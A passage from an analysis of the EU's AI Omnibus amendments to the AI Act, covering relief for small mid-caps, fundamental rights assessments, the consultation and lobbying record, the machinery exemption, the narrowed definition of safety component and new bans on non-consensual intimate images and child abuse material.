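The new article is broader in one respect, because it covers information and documents under the Act generally, while the original covered documents relating to high-risk systems under Annex III. An equality body investigating the benefits software could therefore probably obtain the company's reasons for exempting it, even though the register no longer summarises them.

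### Lighter duties for mid-sized companies

The original Act made some allowances for small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees. The Commission proposed extending several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million, and legislators largely agreed. Small mid-caps can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation and adapt to their size their quality management, the internal procedures for keeping a system compliant.

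BEUC and EDRi objected that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A business with 600 employees can sell recruitment or credit-scoring software that affects a great many people, and it can probably afford a compliance team. The Commission wanted to avoid a sudden increase in paperwork when a growing company hires its 250th employee. It estimated that 1,250 companies would each save about €2,000 a year.

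The objection about documentation is fairly weak, because the simplified form must still cover the elements the Act requires. Companies must also keep the same level of protection however they organise their quality management.

The objection to lower fines is stronger. The original Act capped larger companies' fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The cap for small mid-caps is now the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that sells unlawful recruitment software therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

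BEUC failed to persuade legislators to reject the whole extension, but it obtained two of its fallback demands. The lower maximum fine does not apply to violations of the Act's bans, and a further simplification of quality management remains limited to small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The Commission's proposal did not change this article, but Parliament wanted to require cross-references to the data protection impact assessments that many organisations already carry out under the GDPR. BEUC opposed this because it thought deployers would treat the assessment as a data protection matter and overlook other rights.

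The final law says that deployers "may" include references to their data protection assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where that assessment already meets an obligation under Article 27. The original Act also allowed for overlap and said that the fundamental rights assessment should complement the data protection one. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the duty to assess fundamental rights and accepted that references could avoid repetition. It still feared that some deployers would claim their data protection assessment covered everything.

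For the benefits software, a data protection assessment might thoroughly cover who can see applicants' medical records and how long the office keeps them. It might cover in much less depth whether people with poor language skills end up in the slower pile more often, or how they can challenge a delay. The welfare office's fundamental rights assessment could safely refer to the data protection assessment on medical records, but the office would still have to examine the other questions. The AI Office is to provide a template for fundamental rights assessments, and the questions in it will largely determine whether deployers do that work.

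If the company has exempted its software, however, the welfare office does not have to carry out this assessment, because Article 27 covers only high-risk systems. A mistaken exemption would therefore deprive applicants of both the office's assessment and the safeguards the company should have provided.

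## How the amendments were made: consultation, lobbying and the machinery exemption

The organisations objected to how the EU made the AI Omnibus as well as to its contents. They complained that the Commission had skipped a full impact assessment and listened mainly to companies, and that Parliament and the Council had then rushed through further changes.

### The missing impact assessment

In an impact assessment, the Commission compares several ways of dealing with a problem and estimates the effects of each. Niestadt explains that the Commission's Better Regulation rules require one if a proposal is likely to have a major impact or if the Commission has a choice between policy options. Under an agreement with Parliament and the Council, proposals in the Commission's work programme should normally come with one too. The Commission had announced the digital omnibus in its 2025 work programme.

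The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the amendments. Instead, it published a staff working document with its reasons, the views it had gathered and the expected savings. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth testing against each other. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, on the grounds that the amendments left the Act's scope and substantive requirements alone.

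Parliament and Council soon found options such as shortening the register entries instead of abolishing them and setting fixed start dates. Comparing such options before November 2025 would have been useful, particularly for registration, where the Commission itself estimated only a tiny saving. BEUC had good grounds for saying that the proposal went well beyond a "targeted modification". *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre think tank, makes much the same criticism of the procedure, although by then the talks on the AI part were too far advanced for a proper assessment.

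Lack of time would have been a better defence, because a full assessment could have used up much of the time left for negotiation before August 2026. But the Commission did not give this reason, and it would have justified skipping the assessment only for the new dates.

### Who the Commission consulted

EDRi said the Commission had relied heavily on "reality checks" with industry, meetings at which people who have to apply a law describe their difficulties with it, and had held no proper consultation in the public interest. The second complaint is too strong, because anyone could comment on the planned package between 16 September and 14 October 2025. The Commission received 513 responses, on top of 718 to three broader consultations earlier in the year. According to Niestadt, NGOs and citizens used the autumn call to dispute the need for new dates.

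Organisations responding to the call could not comment on the proposal's clauses because they had not seen them. According to Niestadt, the call mentioned the smooth application of the Act, the needs of small mid-caps and the Act's fit with other EU laws. An organisation reading that in September had little reason to write in defence of Article 49(2). The Commission published its finished proposal 36 days after the call closed.

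Small companies also had their own consultation, with 106 written responses and a meeting for their associations. The Commission lists nothing similar for people whom employers or welfare offices assess with AI. The small companies that answered the autumn call wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, which is closer to EDRi's remedy than to the Commission's.

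The Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which civil society, academics and companies advise the Commission and national governments. The Forum should have given these groups a regular hearing. Applications closed in September 2025, but 30 organisations, including EDRi and BEUC, complained the following April that they still did not know who the members were. Their letter, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, calls the Forum the only formal channel of its kind under the Act and points out that it could have advised on changes to the law and its timetable.

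The Commission announced the appointments to the AI Act Advisory Forum in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, more than three weeks after negotiators had agreed the text. The Forum has five permanent members, including the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and 174 others chosen from more than 700 applicants (FRA, 2026). It first met on 19 June (FRA, 2026), three days after Parliament had passed the law. ECNL, which coordinated the April letter, says in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that the Forum also missed work on guidelines for high-risk systems.

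An earlier Forum probably would not have changed the result. It can only advise, companies sit on it too, and the organisations found other ways to express their views. Its absence mattered more to smaller groups without staff or contacts in Brussels. EDRi's complaint that the Commission "did not make proper use" of the Forum is slightly odd because the Forum did not yet exist, but the Commission was also responsible for its absence.

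### What the Ombudsman decided

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and can criticise them but not overturn their laws. Its *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules*, issued on 23 June 2026, covers three earlier sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability (the first omnibus), farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had found that procedural failings in these cases amounted to maladministration. In the sustainability case, the Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

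She did not rule on the AI Omnibus, and her main finding does not easily apply to it. In all three cases the Commission had skipped steps because it considered the proposals urgent, and she criticised it for never defining urgency. For the AI Omnibus, the Commission said instead that there was nothing to compare. It also published its staff document with the proposal, whereas she had criticised it for publishing similar documents late.

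Her comments on consultation are more relevant. She was not convinced that a call for evidence is enough, because it comes before people can see what the Commission prefers, and she thought it unclear whether reality checks represent everyone fairly. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, goes further and says reality checks give big lobbies disproportionate weight. Neither comment shows who attended the meetings on the AI Act.

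The Commission's planned rules may matter more than the decision. In April 2026 it introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which improve an existing law without significantly changing its aims. It may apply its Better Regulation requirements differently to these initiatives, and would probably classify a proposal like the AI Omnibus as one. Anjinho said it was too early to judge the idea.

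Campaigners have complained to the Ombudsman about another omnibus, on food and animal feed. The Good Lobby's *The Food & Feed Omnibus proposal challenged before the EU Ombudsman* explains that the consumer organisation Foodwatch asked for talks on that proposal to stop until the Commission had assessed its effects. No organisation appears to have published a similar complaint about the AI Omnibus.

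### The comparison with lobbying papers

If companies had more access than others, their requests might be visible in the proposal. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, which both monitor lobbying, looked for such requests. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's text for each main change in the digital package with passages from companies' and trade associations' papers. Most of the analysis concerns data protection, but three findings concern the AI Act.

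The closest match is on registration. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had asked that a provider with concrete reasons for treating its system as low-risk under Article 6(3) not have to register it under Article 49, and the Commission proposed exactly that. The analysis also quotes requests for delay from Meta and two trade associations, DigitalEurope and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Google and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) had asked to extend Article 10(5)'s permission to process sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, as the Commission's Article 4a would have done.

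| Request | From | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration of self-exempted systems | Dot Europe | Yes | No, but a shorter entry |
| Abolish all registration and the databases | DigitalEurope | No | No |
| Delay high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards are published | DigitalEurope | Partly, with final dates | Fixed dates instead |
| Pause the Act's implementation and enforcement | Meta | Only parts of the Act | Only parts of the Act |
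| Allow sensitive data for bias checks on all AI systems | Google, ITI | Yes, with a looser test | Yes, with the strict test |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's section on sensitive data is their weakest. They say the change would let companies gather such data to train AI, but Article 4a allows its use only for detecting and correcting bias. They also quote the proposal's passage on providers of high-risk systems, who already had this permission, so the quotation does not show the extension they criticise.

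Similar wording cannot show who persuaded whom, as the fixed dates in the final law illustrate. CCIA had asked for 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Niestadt, and legislators adopted both. The method of the January analysis would count this as a success for CCIA. But BEUC had also asked that any delay not depend on a later decision, so the same text matches papers from opposite sides.

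The delay also had supporters outside the technology industry. While chairing the Council, Poland had suggested a pause. The late standards were a real problem, regardless of who complained about them, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which brings together employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, later supported linking the dates to the standards. In October 2025, national leaders had asked for more simplification of digital law, though not specifically for a delay.

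The argument that industry lobbying influenced the proposal is stronger for the registration change. Industry's request was specific, the saving was negligible, and it is hard to find anyone outside industry who wanted the change. The Economic and Social Committee, which supported most of the proposal, thought providers should still have to register or notify their exemptions where necessary. Even so, the Commission may have asked companies which duties they found burdensome, believed their answers, and consulted too few others, without any secret deal.

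According to the analysis, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, an increase of about a third. That spending covers every digital law the industry cares about, so it is evidence of the industry's capacity to lobby, not of what happened to one article. Meta had met members of Parliament from three groups on the right and far right 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do not say how often Meta met other parties, so it is hard to tell whether Meta was courting the far right in particular or lobbying everyone more. Members of Parliament also did not write the Commission's proposal, and one of the three groups, Patriots for Europe, later refused to support the compromise.

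The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited the companies and associations to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply, and CCIA declined to comment, according to the Centre's *CCIA did not respond*.

DigitalEurope (2026) replied that large technology companies were a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies, and that each member had one vote and each company paid the same fee. It accused Corporate Europe Observatory of attributing positions to it selectively, and said its own work on the two omnibuses was mainly about industries such as machinery, health technology and energy. This reasonably answers the label "Big Tech", but it does not address the quoted request to abolish registration, and equal votes are weak evidence of which members do most of the drafting.

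DigitalEurope was not satisfied with the proposal either. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asks legislators to settle the dates first, so as to remove "artificial time pressure", and then to examine whether the Act works in practice. A separate vote on the dates might therefore have suited the industry too, though it wanted to use the extra time to reopen more of the Act.

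### Moving machinery to Section B

The biggest change for manufacturers came from Parliament and Council, which moved machinery from Section A of Annex I of the AI Act to Section B. The Commission had not proposed this and had planned to publish guidelines on the overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products in Section A alongside each product's own safety law. Almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B, whose own laws have to include equivalent requirements. Suppose a robot arm has a camera and AI software that stops the arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet both the AI Act's requirements for the software and the Machinery Regulation's requirements for the arm. Now the manufacturer will have to meet only the Machinery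 Regulation, to which the Commission must add rules on AI.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that the two laws might overlap and that machinery has a "specific nature". The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028, the new date for the other Annex I systems. If the Commission does this well and on time, a robot's software should be about as safe as under the original plan, with less paperwork.

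Other parts of the legislators' text weaken the argument about duplication. In another recital, they say the AI Act complements product-safety laws "without duplicating them" and already lets manufacturers combine their procedures. They also created a milder remedy for products that stay in Section A. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the matching AI Act duties there. The legislators do not explain why this remedy would not have been enough for machinery.

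EDRi blames the machinery exemption on pressure from industry and the German government, and says machinery became the central battle of the final negotiations. Business associations did press legislators, writing to them on 12 March to ask for AI rules to go into product laws, but EDRi does not document Germany's part. The exemption is narrower than the plans that would have moved many more products, and toys and medical devices stay in Section A.

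EDRi worries mainly about workers. It says machinery law deals with physical safety and is badly suited to problems such as surveillance, discrimination, the pace of work or a worker's ability to challenge a decision. Part of this fear seems exaggerated, because software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour should still be high-risk under Annex III, even if it runs on a machine. But there is a gap for systems like the robot's camera, which are high-risk only as part of a machine. Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to put trained people in charge of high-risk systems and to inform workers before using one, no longer applies to them, and the recitals do not include it among the rules the Commission is to copy.

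### What counts as a safety component

Legislators also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, automation, performance or quality control does not count. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose.

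EDRi worries that manufacturers will describe risky systems as efficiency tools. Suppose a factory adds software that sets a robot arm's speed to increase output. If an error could swing the arm into a worker, the software is a safety component even if it is marketed only as a way to raise productivity. If the software works as intended but sets a pace that injures workers' wrists over several months, it probably falls outside the definition because nothing has failed. The original definition would probably have missed this case too, since it also depended on a safety function or a dangerous failure. But the manufacturer still makes the first judgement, and the list of exclusions gives it more arguments for leaving a system out.

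### The new bans

Parliament and Council also added two bans to Article 5, the list of forbidden practices. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. A user breaks either ban only by deliberately trying to make the material.

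EDRi and its co-signatories accepted that both harms are grave. Their objections to the drafting mainly concerned the first ban. They feared that vague ideas of intimacy would affect sex workers, sexual health information and research, and that providers would block lawful material to be safe. They also thought the ban focused on body parts and identifiability when the real issue for adults was consent.

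The final text addresses many of these concerns. Whether an image is lawful depends on consent, and the recitals list the body parts covered and exclude cartoons and medical uses. A provider is not liable merely because someone got around reasonable safeguards. The concern about overblocking is harder to dismiss, because the easiest way for a general image generator to comply is to refuse all nudity. A service that makes intimate images with consent must also be able to prove it, which could mean keeping sensitive records about the people depicted.

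The groups also objected to the procedure. Article 112 already lets the Commission review the bans every year and propose new ones, and EDRi said that route would have allowed proper consultation, including with the people affected. It asked why legislators had acted on this harm but not on others, such as emotion recognition in policing and migration, or the export of AI systems that are illegal in the EU.

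Lawmakers replied in the recitals that "nudification" apps had spread so widely that an explicit ban was urgently needed, and that these tools enable large-scale abuse, particularly of women and children. They also had a practical reason to use the AI Omnibus, which was already before them and had a deadline. Article 112 would only have led to a proposal, which Parliament and Council would then have had to negotiate and pass. Criminal law already covers some of this conduct, but prosecuting individual users does not take the tools off the market.
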